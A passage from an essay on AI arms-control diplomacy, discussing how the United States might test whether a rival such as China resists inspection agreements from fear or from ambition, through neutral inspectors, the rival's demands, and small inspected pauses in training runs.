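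A better test is to remove the rival's stated reason for refusing. If a rival objects that American inspectors would steal its research, Washington could offer inspectors from a country both sides trust, who would report only whether a site had broken the rules. A frightened leader should then become more willing to agree, while one playing for time will probably find another objection or ask for a start date late enough to finish the work first.

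The rival's demands can also help reveal its motives. A rival driven by fear should demand limits on the leading state and guarantees that would survive a change of government. One trying to catch up is more likely to ask for chips and access to models while resisting limits on its own program. But this evidence is ambiguous, because a country that is behind may feel unsafe until it has caught up. Building up to an agreed limit would therefore not be a sign of bad faith. Building hidden data centers or storing far more chips than the limit allowed would be more worrying, especially if the leading state had opened its own sites to inspection.

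The rival's response to a visible slowdown by the leading state would reveal the most about its motives. A rival driven by fear would have less to fear and should slow down too, while one driven by ambition would see a better chance of winning and should speed up. The leading state could test this in small steps, such as pausing one large training run for a few weeks under inspection and waiting to see whether the rival did the same, so that it would lose little of its lead if it had misjudged the rival.

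Even this test could mislead in China's case. If most specialists are right that Beijing is not racing to AGI, its programs might not change speed, because fear of the United States was never driving them. Companies such as Alibaba or Moonshot might also speed up to win customers even if the government wanted to slow down. An order from Beijing that held these companies back and hurt their business would be much stronger evidence than anything its diplomats said.
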